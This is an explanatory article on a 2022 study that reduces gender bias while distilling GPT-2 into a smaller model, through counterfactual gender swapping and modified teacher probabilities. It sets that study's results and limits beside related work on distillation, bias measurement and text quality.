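# Reducing gender bias while distilling a language model: the 2022 counterfactual role reversal study by Umang Gupta, Rahul Gupta and colleagues

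## Distillation, gender bias and the question of whether one worsens the other

Knowledge distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of a larger trained model, the teacher. The student can run on hardware that could not support the teacher, such as a phone or a home assistant. Language models learn associations between gender and occupation from their training text. A model may continue the same sentence with different jobs depending on whether it is about a woman or a man, and a student that imitates such a model will tend to do the same.

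In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) proposed reducing this bias during compression by swapping gendered words in the training text and changing the probabilities that the student learns from. They call the method Equitable Role Alteration (ERA). The paper appeared in May 2022 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its ten authors came from Amazon Alexa, the University of Southern California, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Harvard. The first author, Umang Gupta, did part of the work as an Alexa intern.

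Rahul Gupta, then at Amazon Alexa, is the seventh author, and the paper lists him and Umang Gupta as its two contacts. He is now a senior science manager and leads responsible-AI work in Amazon's Artificial General Intelligence organisation, according to the company's *Building trust into AI*. His web page describes his research as responsible AI for large language models, from evaluation benchmarks to the analysis and mitigation of bias. The benchmarks he lists include BOLD, the dataset used for the 2022 study's main results.

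### What the student learns from

The study uses GPT-2, an OpenAI model that computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, a program samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The teacher is the small version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. The student, DistilGPT-2, has six layers.

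A student could train on text alone, but each real sentence reveals only which word happened to come next. The teacher's probabilities also show how plausible every other word would have been, and that extra information makes learning faster and more accurate. Gupta and colleagues therefore write the training objective, or loss, as a sum of two terms:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_t \Big[\, \mathrm{CE}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\, x_t\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

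θ stands for the student's weights, t for a position in the text, x_t for the actual token at that position, and x_{<t} for all the tokens before it. P_θ is the student's set of probabilities for the next token, and P_teacher is the teacher's. Training adjusts the weights to make the total as small as possible.

CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the real token. If the text continues with "nurse", the term is 0.69 if the student gave that word a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it gave 0.05. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary and is zero only when they are the same for every token.

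Bias can enter through either term. As an invented example, suppose the teacher gives "nurse" ten times as much probability after "She works as a" as after "He works as a". The KL term then penalises a student that treats the two openings alike. If the training text mentions female nurses more often than male ones, the cross-entropy term also pushes the student to associate nursing with women. It is therefore unsurprising that distillation copies bias. Whether it adds any is harder to determine, because the answer depends on what one measures.

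### Perplexity and the equitability ratio

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. It is e raised to the average cross-entropy per token on text held back from training. A model with a perplexity of 25 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 25 tokens. On WikiText-2, a test set drawn from Wikipedia, the teacher scores 25.17. The public DistilGPT-2, which the company Hugging Face distributes, scores 39.25, and the plain student that Gupta and colleagues trained for comparison scores 40.88. They attribute the gap between their student and DistilGPT-2 to having used only a tenth of the training corpus.

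To measure bias, the researchers first use the profession prompts in BOLD, 10,195 sentence openings from Wikipedia in 18 groups of professions, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". The model completes each one. A program then looks up each word's vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses near each other. It projects the vector onto the line from "he" to "she", where a word like "woman" falls towards the "she" end. The text's score is that of its most strongly gendered word. A text counts as female-leaning or male-leaning if its score passes 0.25 in either direction, and as neutral otherwise.

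Earlier researchers had adjusted these vectors to try to remove gender from neutral words, so that "nurse" alone should not make a text count as female. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such vectors still contain some gender information.

Within each profession group, let m be the number of male-leaning texts and f the number of female-leaning ones. The equitability ratio is the smaller of m/f and f/m. It is 0.56 for 100 male-leaning and 56 female-leaning texts, and 1 for 50 of each. The study reports the average ratio over the 18 groups and also the minimum, which is the ratio for the least balanced group.

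The ratio does not show which gender is in the majority, so 0.56 could mean more texts about men or more about women. It also ignores neutral texts, so a model that writes 980 neutral texts, ten about men and ten about women gets the same perfect score as one that writes 500 about each. In a group with few gendered texts, a handful of completions can change the ratio a lot. Six of the seven people who published BOLD in 2021, including Rahul Gupta, also co-wrote the 2022 study, which raises a question of independence. Such overlap is common in a young field and does not discredit the numbers, but it makes results on other teams' tests more valuable.

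### Does distillation add bias?

Gupta and colleagues found that distillation worsened gender bias on their own measure. The average equitability ratio was 0.561 for the teacher, 0.508 for the public DistilGPT-2 and 0.492 for the student they trained. The minimum also fell, from 0.311 for the teacher to 0.199 and 0.237 for the two students. The averages varied by only about 0.01 over five evaluation runs, so chance in the generated text is unlikely to explain the drop. But those runs don't measure how much the result would change if the student were trained again. It seems fair to say, as Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) did in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, that the study assumed compression makes models unfair and then showed this for one setup.

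*Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined the cause more directly. It studied DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. It measured bias with the Sentence Embedding Association Test (SEAT), which places words in bland sentences such as "This is a ..." and calculates, for example, whether the model's internal vectors for male names lie closer to those for career words than the vectors for female names do. Higher scores mean stronger stereotypes. Students with fewer layers tended to be more biased, with a correlation of −0.82 between the number of layers and bias.

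They also removed parts of the loss one at a time. With the full loss, the average score over six gender tests was 0.992. Without the term that ties the student to the teacher's probabilities, they report an average of 0.670, though the six scores they list average 0.697. Removing the term also lowered the model's score by 1.5 points on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. The fall in bias is weaker evidence that imitation itself does harm than the averages suggest, because nearly three quarters of it comes from a single test, which pairs gendered names with mathematics and the arts, and bias went up on two of the other tests.

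Ahn and colleagues' remedy closely resembles ERA. Whenever a gendered word appears, they blend its input vector with that of its opposite-gender partner in a random proportion, and blend the teacher's outputs for the two words in the same proportion. This technique, mixup, lowered the SEAT average to 0.738 and left the GLUE average at 76.7. Distilling from a teacher that others had already debiased gave a SEAT average of 0.836. Blending the teacher's output vectors instead made matters slightly worse, and Ahn and colleagues could not explain why.

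In a broader experiment, Hessenthaler and colleagues trained three BERT teachers from different random starting points, distilled them into students of many sizes, and tested for gender, racial, age and illness bias. Students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers. Since a 12-layer student is as large as its teacher, lost capacity cannot account for the whole effect. On most tests, bias peaked at four layers and mostly declined below that, where the students' accuracy began to drop steeply. Bias scores also varied widely between teachers trained in the same way, and depended on which teacher layers were copied into the student before training.

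Gupta and colleagues were answering Xu and Hu (2022), who had distilled GPT-2 into students with four to ten layers and reached the opposite view in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*. Xu and Hu used WinoBias, a set of paired sentences that differ only in whether a pronoun fits an occupational stereotype, and counted how often each model preferred the sentence that went against the stereotype. Smaller students preferred it more often. On StereoSet, which covers race, nationality and profession as well as gender, they found no clear trend. They said the bias experiment might be too weak for a firm conclusion, and that its main weakness was that the less biased models were also worse language models.

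The same problem appears far more starkly in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias* (Gonçalves and Strubell, 2023), which compared two public models with their distilled versions. On CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a score of 50 means that a model prefers the stereotyped sentence half the time. The StereoSet language score measures how often a model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one.

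| Model | CrowS-Pairs, gender | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet language score | SEAT, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.25 | 60.28 | 84.17 | 0.620 |
| DistilBERT | 51.15 | 51.55 | 53.87 | 0.138 |
| RoBERTa | 60.15 | 66.32 | 88.95 | 0.940 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 52.87 | 64.28 | 89.19 | 0.999 |

DistilBERT scores as almost neutral on bias, but its language score fell sharply. A model that understood no English would get the neutral score of 50 on CrowS-Pairs, because it would choose between the two sentences at random. DistilRoBERTa is more informative because it kept its language ability. Its bias fell clearly on CrowS-Pairs, fell slightly on StereoSet and rose slightly on SEAT.

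The equitability ratio probably reacts differently to a weak model. Such a model's gendered words follow their frequency in the training text, so guessing does not move its ratio towards 1. If male words are more common there, a student that has lost some of the teacher's detailed knowledge about each profession may default to "he", which would lower its ratio. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a similar effect in machine translation, where a student trained on only the teacher's most likely output sees frequent words too often. Training on several translations of each sentence reduced gender bias in that study. The same loss of ability could therefore improve a model's result on CrowS-Pairs and worsen it on BOLD. This is a conjecture, but the separate counts of male-leaning and female-leaning texts would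 partly test it.

Differences between tests cannot explain all of the conflicting results. Ahn and colleagues measured a SEAT average of 0.992 for the DistilBERT they trained on 30% of the original corpus, while Gonçalves and Strubell measured 0.138 for the public DistilBERT on the same six tests. The sharp drop in the public model's language score is also odd, because Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, say it keeps up to 95% of BERT's performance. The way the tests were run may be at fault. When Leteno and colleagues trained both models to identify people's occupations from short biographies, DistilBERT was about as fair as BERT for most occupations and fairer for those with the most uneven gender balance.

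Work from 2026 has better controls and makes smaller claims. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, compared distilled models with copies trained on the same prompts with human-written answers, which separates the effect of distillation from the effect of further training. The test questions cover many social groups, and some give no basis for choosing between two people, so the right answer is "unknown". One small model, Gemma-2-2B, reliably chose "unknown" on such questions before the extra training. Distillation turned 10% to 15% of those refusals into a choice of one person, compared with 6% to 10% for ordinary training. But the wrong answers contradicted the stereotype almost as often as they matched it, and for a model whose refusals were already erratic, the two kinds of training did not differ consistently. Rath also found a distilled model that seemed to have cut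 its stereotyped answers by 20 percentage points, mostly because it had started choosing "unknown" where the text did supply an answer. Among the answers where it chose a person, the drop was under five points.

In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) studied models that turn documents into vectors for matching candidates to jobs. After distillation, the average similarity between men's and women's biographies within the same profession fell from 0.776 to 0.599, while a different kind of training left it at 0.764. But when Yadav re-centred the vectors, which should not matter if the effect is real, the difference became unstable and in some cases reversed. The remaining effect is a small increase in stereotyped associations on StereoSet.

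The idea that distillation damages more than accuracy was still current in November 2026, when Shubham, Vyas and colleagues published *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*. The paper presents a way to correct student models after training, without the original distillation data. The method improved the students' scores for truthfulness and ethical judgement by 1.6% to 8.6% and made perplexity at most 1.6% worse. However, the experiments do not test gender bias, and they compare students before and after repair, not students with their teachers, so they offer no new evidence on whether distillation caused the faults.

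On balance, the evidence supports the claim that distillation made this GPT-2 student less even-handed on this measure, but not a general rule that distillation worsens gender bias. The case for ERA does not depend on such a rule, because even a student that copied its teacher perfectly would have an equitability ratio of 0.561, well short of 1.

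## Making the counterfactual text and training the student

ERA extends ordinary distillation with a second copy of the training text, in which the genders are swapped, and a rule for merging the teacher's predictions for the two copies. Gupta and colleagues tried each addition alone and then both together.

### Swapping the gendered words

A program looks up each word of a training text in a list of paired male and female words and replaces every match with its partner. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a software engineer who is a mother of two becomes a father of two. The job stays the same, so the student is trained on text that pairs it with both genders.

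The technique goes back to Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, who named it counterfactual data augmentation in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). For ERA, the researchers took most of their word pairs from the makers of WinoBias and added about 60, such as "she'll" and "he'll" or "housewife" and "househusband". A few of the additions are odd, such as the pairing of "feminism" with "masculism", a word that hardly occurs in real text.

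GPT-2 processes text as tokens, and a word may have more tokens than its partner. A swap can shift everything after it, so that the 40th token of the original no longer corresponds to the 40th token of the counterfactual. The second part of the method compares the teacher's predictions at matching points in the two texts, so the researchers converted the word list into a list of tokens and swapped those directly. In the question "Your father was a drummer in a rock band?", token 2988 ("father") becomes token 2802 ("mother") and the other nine tokens stay the same. GPT-2 has different tokens for "he", "He" and "he" with a space in front, so the list needs an entry for each variant.

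About 78% of the training sequences contained a listed word, and the researchers made one counterfactual for each of these. The share is high partly because a sequence can be up to 1,024 tokens long, which is several hundred words.

To see how often the swap goes wrong, the researchers read 500 counterfactual sentences and found errors in 22, or 4.4%. Most were mismatched pronouns. For example, a baseball report on Onelki Garcia kept his name but changed the pronoun, producing "she only allowed 1 hit". Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 6.5%. The share of training sequences with at least one error is probably higher, because a long sequence contains many sentences.

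### What word lists miss

First names are the largest gap. Lu and colleagues used a more careful version of the swap that left a pronoun alone if it referred to a named person, which avoids calling Elizabeth a king. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that this can make bias worse. If a text calls Tom a successful executive and then refers to him as "he", the careful version adds an unchanged copy of the passage, so the training set links "he" with "executive" twice.

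Their alternative also swapped names. They took the 2,500 most common names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired names that were similar in frequency and in how strongly they indicate gender. Without the second condition, a name that both genders use, such as Taylor, might turn into John. On three tests of stereotyped association in word vectors, the average bias score was 0.95 with name swapping and 1.39 for the best version without it. Name swapping addresses the most common kind of error in the ERA check, although a name as rare as Onelki is probably not on the list.

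A smaller problem is that "her" corresponds to "him" in some sentences and "his" in others, so a list that gives each word a single partner gets one of the two uses wrong. Lu and colleagues' careful version uses the word's part of speech to choose between them.

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that plain swapping produces text unlike anything the model saw in training, and that this damages its command of language. After swapping the gendered words as before, they ask a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rephrase each result with more context. They then discard the 30% of rewritten sentences whose meaning the smaller model is least certain about. To estimate that uncertainty, they sample several rephrasings, group the ones that mean the same thing and measure how widely the probability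 spreads over the groups.

Compared with plain swapping, rewriting mainly benefits language ability. On StereoSet, GPT-2's language score was 77.46 before any debiasing, 69.61 after training on plainly swapped text and 75.25 after training on the rewritten text. The stereotype score, where 50 is neutral, fell from 63.17 to 57.34 with plain swapping and to 56.13 with rewriting, a small improvement over plain swapping. The filter also removes sentences that the small model predicts poorly, which are not necessarily the ones with a mismatched pronoun.

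Using another model to rephrase sentences would work for only one of ERA's two parts. The rephrased sentences could serve as extra training text, but their tokens would no longer line up with those of the originals, so there would be no matching positions at which to compare the teacher's predictions.

Crude swapping can reduce gender bias despite its errors. *Rewriting History* (2025) changed the gender of pronouns in training documents that mention stereotyped professions, which made models of two sizes less biased. The model with a billion parameters started out more biased than the other and improved more.

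### Combining the teacher's two predictions

For every position in a text, the teacher makes two predictions of the next token, one from the original context and one from the counterfactual. Here z stands for the logarithms of the probabilities from the original context, and z′ for those from the counterfactual at the matching position. Gupta and colleagues tested four ways of combining z and z′, each time rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

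As an invented example, suppose the vocabulary has only three words. After "She works as a", the teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 0.6, "engineer" 0.1 and "teacher" 0.3. After "He works as a", it gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The student's new targets for the "She" text are:

| Operation | Formula | "nurse" | "engineer" | "teacher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expMean | $\log\frac{e^{z}+e^{z'}}{2}$ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
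| mean | $\frac{z+z'}{2}$ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| max | $\max(z, z')$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| swap | $z'$ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

ExpMean is the ordinary average of the two probabilities. Mean averages their logarithms, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the product of the probabilities. For "nurse" that is √(0.6 × 0.1), or about 0.245. "Engineer" gets the same value and "teacher" gets 0.3. Dividing each by their sum, 0.79, gives the figures in the table. Max takes the larger probability for each word, which gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and divides each by their sum, 1.5.

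Mean favours words that are plausible for both genders, which is why "teacher" ranks higher. It also sharply lowers the probability of words that fit only one. Before rescaling, a word with a probability of 0.2 in one context and 0.0001 in the other gets about 0.004 under mean, 0.1 under expMean and 0.2 under max.

Swap reverses the teacher's predictions for the two contexts rather than bringing them together, so "engineer" becomes the likely job for a woman and "nurse" the likely job for a man. If it reduces bias, this is presumably because swap counteracts the real text, in which women are still more often nurses.

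### Adding the counterfactual text to the training set

Changing the teacher's probabilities affects only the KL term of the distillation loss, which compares the student with the teacher. Adding counterfactual texts also affects the cross-entropy term, because the student trains on them just as it does on the originals.

| Method | What the cross-entropy term teaches | What the KL term teaches |
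|---|---|---|
| Teacher-probability modification alone | Original text, with its imbalances | Combined predictions |
| Counterfactual data augmentation alone | Both versions of each text | The teacher's own predictions, which still depend on gender |
| Both | Both versions of each text | Combined predictions |

Suppose the training text contains "She works as a nurse". With modification alone, the KL term treats "nurse" and "engineer" equally, but the cross-entropy term still trains the student to link "she" with "nurse". With augmentation alone, the student also trains on "He works as a nurse", which balances the text. But the teacher still gives "nurse" a probability of, say, 0.6 after "She works as a" and 0.1 after "He works as a", and the KL term trains the student to copy that difference. Gupta and colleagues say this is probably why either change alone left GPT-2 less balanced than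 both together.

When the researchers used both changes, they tried combining the teacher's predictions for only the original texts and for both the original and counterfactual texts. The results were similar, and they report those from combining predictions for both.

Augmentation makes nearly every gendered passage appear twice. Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected that this duplication gives a training set strange statistics, with almost all words occurring an even number of times. They preferred to replace each document with its counterfactual at random, with a probability of one half. That keeps the training set at its original size, but the student is no longer trained on both versions of a passage.

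### Two consequences of the formulas

Gupta and colleagues do not discuss either of the following points, which are inferences from the formulas as printed.

The original and counterfactual sequences are identical until the first gendered word, so the teacher makes the same prediction for both, and all four operations return it unchanged. This affects the BOLD test, where some prompts, such as "A flight nurse is a registered", mention no gender. If the teacher gives "she" a higher probability than "he" as the first pronoun after such an opening, the modified target has the same bias. Even the full method leaves that part of the KL term uncorrected. Augmentation helps here because the student sees the passage once with "she" and once with "he", so it should improve the BOLD results more than modification does.

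The gap is smaller than it seems because the first gendered word often comes early in a sequence of up to 1,024 tokens. After that word, the two contexts differ, and the combined target can also change the predicted pronoun for someone introduced later.

The second, less welcome consequence is that the formulas also change the probabilities of pronouns, because they apply to every word in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "She lost" the teacher gives "her" a probability of 0.5, "his" 0.01 and "the" 0.49, and that after "He lost" the probabilities of "her" and "his" are reversed. For the "She" text, expMean then sets "her" and "his" to 0.255 each. Max gives each about a third. Mean gives each about 0.11 and moves most of the probability to "the". Swap makes "his" 50 times as likely as "her". All four remove the information from the teacher that "her" is the natural continuation, which is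 a matter of grammar rather than a stereotype.

The cross-entropy term helps preserve pronoun agreement, because in the real text "she lost" is mostly followed by "her" rather than "his". The counterfactual texts also help, since swapping every pronoun in a passage keeps them consistent, apart from the errors with names. The student should therefore still learn agreement, though perhaps less firmly, but the study doesn't test this. Perplexity would reflect only some of the damage, because pronouns are a small share of all tokens. Weaker agreement might even improve the equitability ratio, because a student that is unsure whether to write "he" or "she" could produce more even counts.

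*DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) suggests that counterfactual data augmentation may make a model less confident about a person's gender even when the sentence settles it. It tested models that fill in missing words, using some sentences that leave gender open and others that settle it. On the sentences that settle it, a high score means that the model strongly prefers one gender. Augmentation cut BERT's score on these from 58.02 to 34.05, while raising its neutrality score on the open sentences from 63.91 to 86.44. The augmented model still filled the gap with a gendered word almost as often, but it was less confident about which gender to choose. Because the score measures how strong the preference is and not whether it is correct, the drop is better evidence of lost confidence than of lost accuracy. DistilBERT scored only 30.05 on the sentences that settle gender,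 without any debiasing, which suggests that distillation alone may weaken a model's knowledge of which gender a sentence calls for.

The two kinds of knowledge also seem hard to separate inside a model. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) switched off the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to stereotyped predictions of gender. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%. But on questions where the text determines the gender, the probability of the right answer also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. The change would have looked like a success on a test that covered only stereotypes. Switching off neurons is much cruder than distillation, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in ERA.

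How much this matters depends on how the model is used. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) argues that a chatbot should keep using a person's preferred pronouns once it knows them, and that debiasing should therefore remove stereotypes but keep this kind of information.

A fairly simple fix would be to swap the probabilities of paired words, such as "his" and "her", in the counterfactual prediction before combining the two predictions. The 0.5 that the teacher gives "his" after "He lost" would then count towards "her" in the "She" text, so the pronouns would still agree. The probabilities of "nurse" and "engineer" would combine as before.

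Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found the same problem in a different kind of training, which rewards a model for good answers. One of their methods penalises the model when its next-token probabilities differ between two prompts that are identical except for gender or race. They note that this also penalises harmless differences in names and pronouns. Another method swaps the demographic words in the answers to one prompt before comparing them with the answers to the other. The AI models that judged the answers gave this method the highest scores, but it only slowed the growth of bias during training.

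### The training recipe

The six-layer student starts as a copy of the even-numbered layers of its 12-layer teacher, GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues trained it for three passes over 10% of OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web text that OpenAI used for GPT-2. They used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 1,600 sequences. Each pass took five to eight hours on eight V100 graphics processors.

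The two terms of the loss each have a weight of 0.5. The KL term uses a temperature of 2, which means dividing the models' raw scores for each token by 2 before converting them into probabilities. This flattens the distribution, so less likely tokens have more influence on the student. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 become about 0.47, 0.19 and 0.33.

The training recipe comes from DistilBERT but omits its third term, which pulls the student's internal vectors towards the teacher's. The researchers dropped this term because they saw no easy way to correct bias in those vectors, whereas output probabilities are easy to combine. Yet they also copied half of the teacher's layers directly into the student, along with any bias those layers contain, which only later training can remove.

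The same procedure can reduce bias without making the model smaller. In that case GPT-2 small is both teacher and student, and the student starts from all of the teacher's weights.

Delobelle and Berendt (2022), in *Fair Distillation*, made nearly the opposite choices. Their method, FairDistillation, is for models that fill in missing words, and it makes no counterfactual text. Whenever the teacher predicts a missing word, a program replaces the teacher's probabilities for "he" and "she" with their average. If the teacher gives "he" 0.6 and "she" 0.2 in "___ is a doctor", the student's target is 0.4 for each.

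This corrects the choice of pronoun after a neutral mention of a job, where ERA's combined predictions cannot have any effect, but it doesn't change which jobs a model predicts after "she". It also applies the rule regardless of the rest of the sentence, so it risks breaking pronoun agreement at least as much as ERA does. Delobelle and Berendt suggest context-dependent rules as future work. Like ERA when it modifies only the teacher's probabilities, the method does not correct the loss on the real text.

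The FairDistillation student starts from random weights to avoid inheriting the teacher's associations. It is hard to say how much this helped. On one English measure of bias, where positive scores indicate stereotyping, BERT scored 1.16, the ordinary DistilBERT −0.27 and the FairDistillation student −0.16, so plain distillation had already produced most of the change. In Dutch, the number of professions for which the model preferred "she" to "he" rose from one to 15, but the student scored 1.14 on the Dutch version of the same measure, no better than its teacher's 1.13. The English student also scored 38.5 on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, much worse than DistilBERT's 51.3. The random start, the different training text and the pronoun rule could each have contributed to the lower score, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

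## Measuring the gain in generated text and its cost

Gupta and colleagues had each model complete the BOLD profession prompts in at most 100 tokens. They sampled each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9, which excludes very improbable words. They ran the evaluation five times for each model and averaged the results.

### Results for the six-layer student

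| How the student was trained | Average equitability ratio | Minimum equitability ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 0.492 | 0.237 | 40.88 |
| Teacher-probability modification alone (max) | 0.565 | 0.313 | 41.11 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation alone | 0.748 | 0.497 | 40.93 |
| Both | 0.901 | 0.713 | 41.73 |
| Distillation, then fine-tuning on original and swapped text | 0.869 | 0.632 | 41.63 |

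With both changes, the student model generates about 90 texts that lean towards the rarer gender for every 100 that lean towards the other, up from about 49. In the least balanced group of professions, the figure rises from about 24 to 71.

Augmentation alone raises the average by 0.256, compared with 0.073 for modification alone. This is consistent with modification being unable to change the teacher's first choice of pronoun after a prompt that mentions no gender. Together they raise the average by 0.409, more than the sum of their separate effects, so modification helps more once the training text is balanced.

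The choice of operation matters less, except for mean. With modification alone, mean averaged 0.499, barely better than plain distillation, while expMean averaged 0.576 and swap 0.587, both close to max. With augmentation added, expMean reached 0.892 at the same perplexity as max. The researchers used max in their later tests because its results were the most consistent.

The full method raises perplexity by about 2%, far less than the increase from compression itself. Compression raises it by 62%, from the teacher's 25.17 to 40.88. Nearly all of the method's 2% increase comes from combining the teacher's predictions, since augmentation alone adds only 0.05 to perplexity.

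### Fine-tuning after distillation

An alternative to ERA is to distil first and correct the bias later. The researchers tested this by training the public DistilGPT-2 further on the original and counterfactual texts, using only the cross-entropy term and no teacher. This gave an average ratio of 0.869, only 0.032 below the full method.

That lead is larger than the spread between evaluation runs, which was about 0.019 for the full method and 0.014 for the fine-tuned model, so these two models probably differ. However, each was trained only once, and it is unknown how much retraining would change either figure.

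Gupta and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned model had a slight advantage in perplexity, because Hugging Face had distilled it on the whole corpus rather than a tenth of it. Its perplexity rose 6% during fine-tuning, from 39.25 to 41.63. Some of that rise may have nothing to do with gender, since the researchers kept the learning rate they had used for distillation and did not fine-tune a copy on unswapped text for comparison.

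Training on the swapped text gave 0.869 without a teacher but 0.748 with an uncorrected one. The starting models differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the teacher's predictions limited the student's improvement. Much of the benefit of modifying those predictions may therefore come from reducing a problem that fine-tuning without a teacher never had.

### The same method without compression

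The researchers also applied ERA to GPT-2 small without shrinking it.

| How GPT-2 small was trained | Average equitability ratio | Minimum equitability ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.561 | 0.311 | 25.17 |
| Teacher-probability modification alone (max) | 0.489 | 0.268 | 26.97 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation alone | 0.821 | 0.598 | 26.60 |
| Both | 0.884 | 0.687 | 27.61 |
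| Fine-tuning on original and swapped text | 0.899 | 0.673 | 28.56 |

Here, modification alone made the model less balanced than before. The researchers suggest that the cross-entropy term dominated, so the student learned mainly from the uncorrected text. Another explanation is that further training on this text would have lowered the ratio anyway. The researchers trained a plain six-layer student for comparison but did not train a plain copy of GPT-2 small, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of max from that of extra training.

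The same gap makes the increase in perplexity hard to interpret. The full method raised perplexity by almost 10%, but augmentation alone raised it by nearly 6%, and in the six-layer student augmentation barely raised it at all. Much of the increase may therefore come from continued training rather than from correcting bias.

Fine-tuning and ERA achieved similar gender balance in this setting. Their scores, 0.899 and 0.884, differ by about as much as scores vary between runs. ERA's perplexity was about 3% better, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the KL term, because it keeps the student close to a good language model while it learns from the altered text. The better perplexity is the best argument for choosing ERA over plain fine-tuning when the model stays the same size.

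### A correction that changes only the prompt

The researchers also compared ERA with a method that Sheng, Chang and colleagues published in 2020, which does not change the model's weights. Instead, a program searches for a string of tokens that, when placed before the prompt, makes a small set of hand-picked, fair texts more likely. The string need not make sense; for DistilGPT-2, the search produced "genomes genomes Parables Nutrition Nutrition Mathematics".

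With this string, DistilGPT-2 had an average ratio of 0.590, up from 0.508. GPT-2 small, with a ready-made string from the 2020 paper, reached 0.839. But the text was poor, and GPT-2 small sometimes wrote about the words in the string instead of the profession. Gupta and colleagues think the search fits its small set of texts too closely to work on prompts as varied as BOLD's.

The figure of 0.839 also points to a weakness in the measure. A model that ignores the profession in the prompt has little opportunity to stereotype it, so it can get a high equitability ratio while producing poor text. The ratio is only informative alongside evidence that the text is still good.

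### The quality of the text

The researchers automatically measured what they call fluency, the perplexity of the generated text under a larger model, GPT-2 large. Lower scores are better. The plain student scored 80.6 and the full method 85.4, which suggests that the method did little damage to fluency.

The fluency scores vary widely, though. The student trained with expMean alone scored 230, with a spread of 263 between runs. The fine-tuned student scored 521, six times worse than the full method, while the fine-tuned GPT-2 small scored 54.6, almost the same as the original model's 54.0. Gupta and colleagues traced the variation to very high values in a single profession group, and they consider perplexity on real text more reliable. The fluency scores are too noisy to show that a student trained with ERA produces better text than a fine-tuned one.

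Human judgements are more useful here. Four volunteers rated the output of three versions of GPT-2 small for 300 prompts, from 1 (very poor) to 6 (excellent). Each text received three ratings, and the researchers kept only those on which at least two people agreed. The original model averaged 3.01 and the version corrected with ERA 2.71. The volunteers also ranked the three outputs for each prompt, with 3 as the best. The original averaged 2.55 and the corrected version 2.34.

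The paper reports the same average, 1.12, and the same spread for the prompt-string method in both tasks. The scales differ, so one of the two results may be a copying error. Either score would put the method far behind.

Gupta and colleagues say the original and corrected models are similar in quality. The drop of 0.30 is small but probably real. If most of the ratings passed the filter, the drop is more than three times the error expected from the choice of prompts. The volunteers also knew what the study was about, which may have led them to rate the corrected model more generously.

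None of this text was good by current standards. Under the instructions, a score of 3 meant text that a human most likely did not write. One of the corrected model's passages scored at least 4, yet it begins by calling a clinical pharmaceutical scientist a "licensed, practicing uthymologist", a profession that does not exist.

The bigger limitation is that the volunteers rated only the uncompressed model's text. The six-layer student, the paper's main subject, generates much weaker text, and the only evidence about that text comes from automatic scores.

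### Could texts that mix "he" and "she" raise the ratio?

Combining the teacher's predictions may weaken pronoun agreement, which the scoring program would not detect. The program labels a text by its most strongly gendered word, so a text that calls the same nurse "he" and then "she" still counts as male-leaning or female-leaning. If the two words' vectors have the same length, their scores are equal and opposite, and the label depends on some other gendered word or on how the program breaks a tie.

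If texts that mix pronouns are labelled at random, they move the ratio towards 1. Suppose a model writes 134 male-leaning and 66 female-leaning texts, a ratio of 0.49. If half of each group then begins to mix pronouns, and the labels of these 100 texts split evenly between male and female, the counts become 117 and 83. The ratio rises to 0.71, although the model associates jobs with gender as strongly as before.

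This probably explains at most a small part of ERA's gain. About 85% of the gendered texts would have to be mixed to raise the ratio from 0.49 to 0.90. The volunteers who judged grammar and consistency would surely have marked a model down heavily for that, though they saw only the uncompressed model. The fine-tuned student is stronger evidence, because it reached 0.869 without any combined predictions, so a high ratio does not require them. If mixed texts did inflate the ratio, they most likely did so in the step from 0.748 to 0.901, where modification is added to augmentation.

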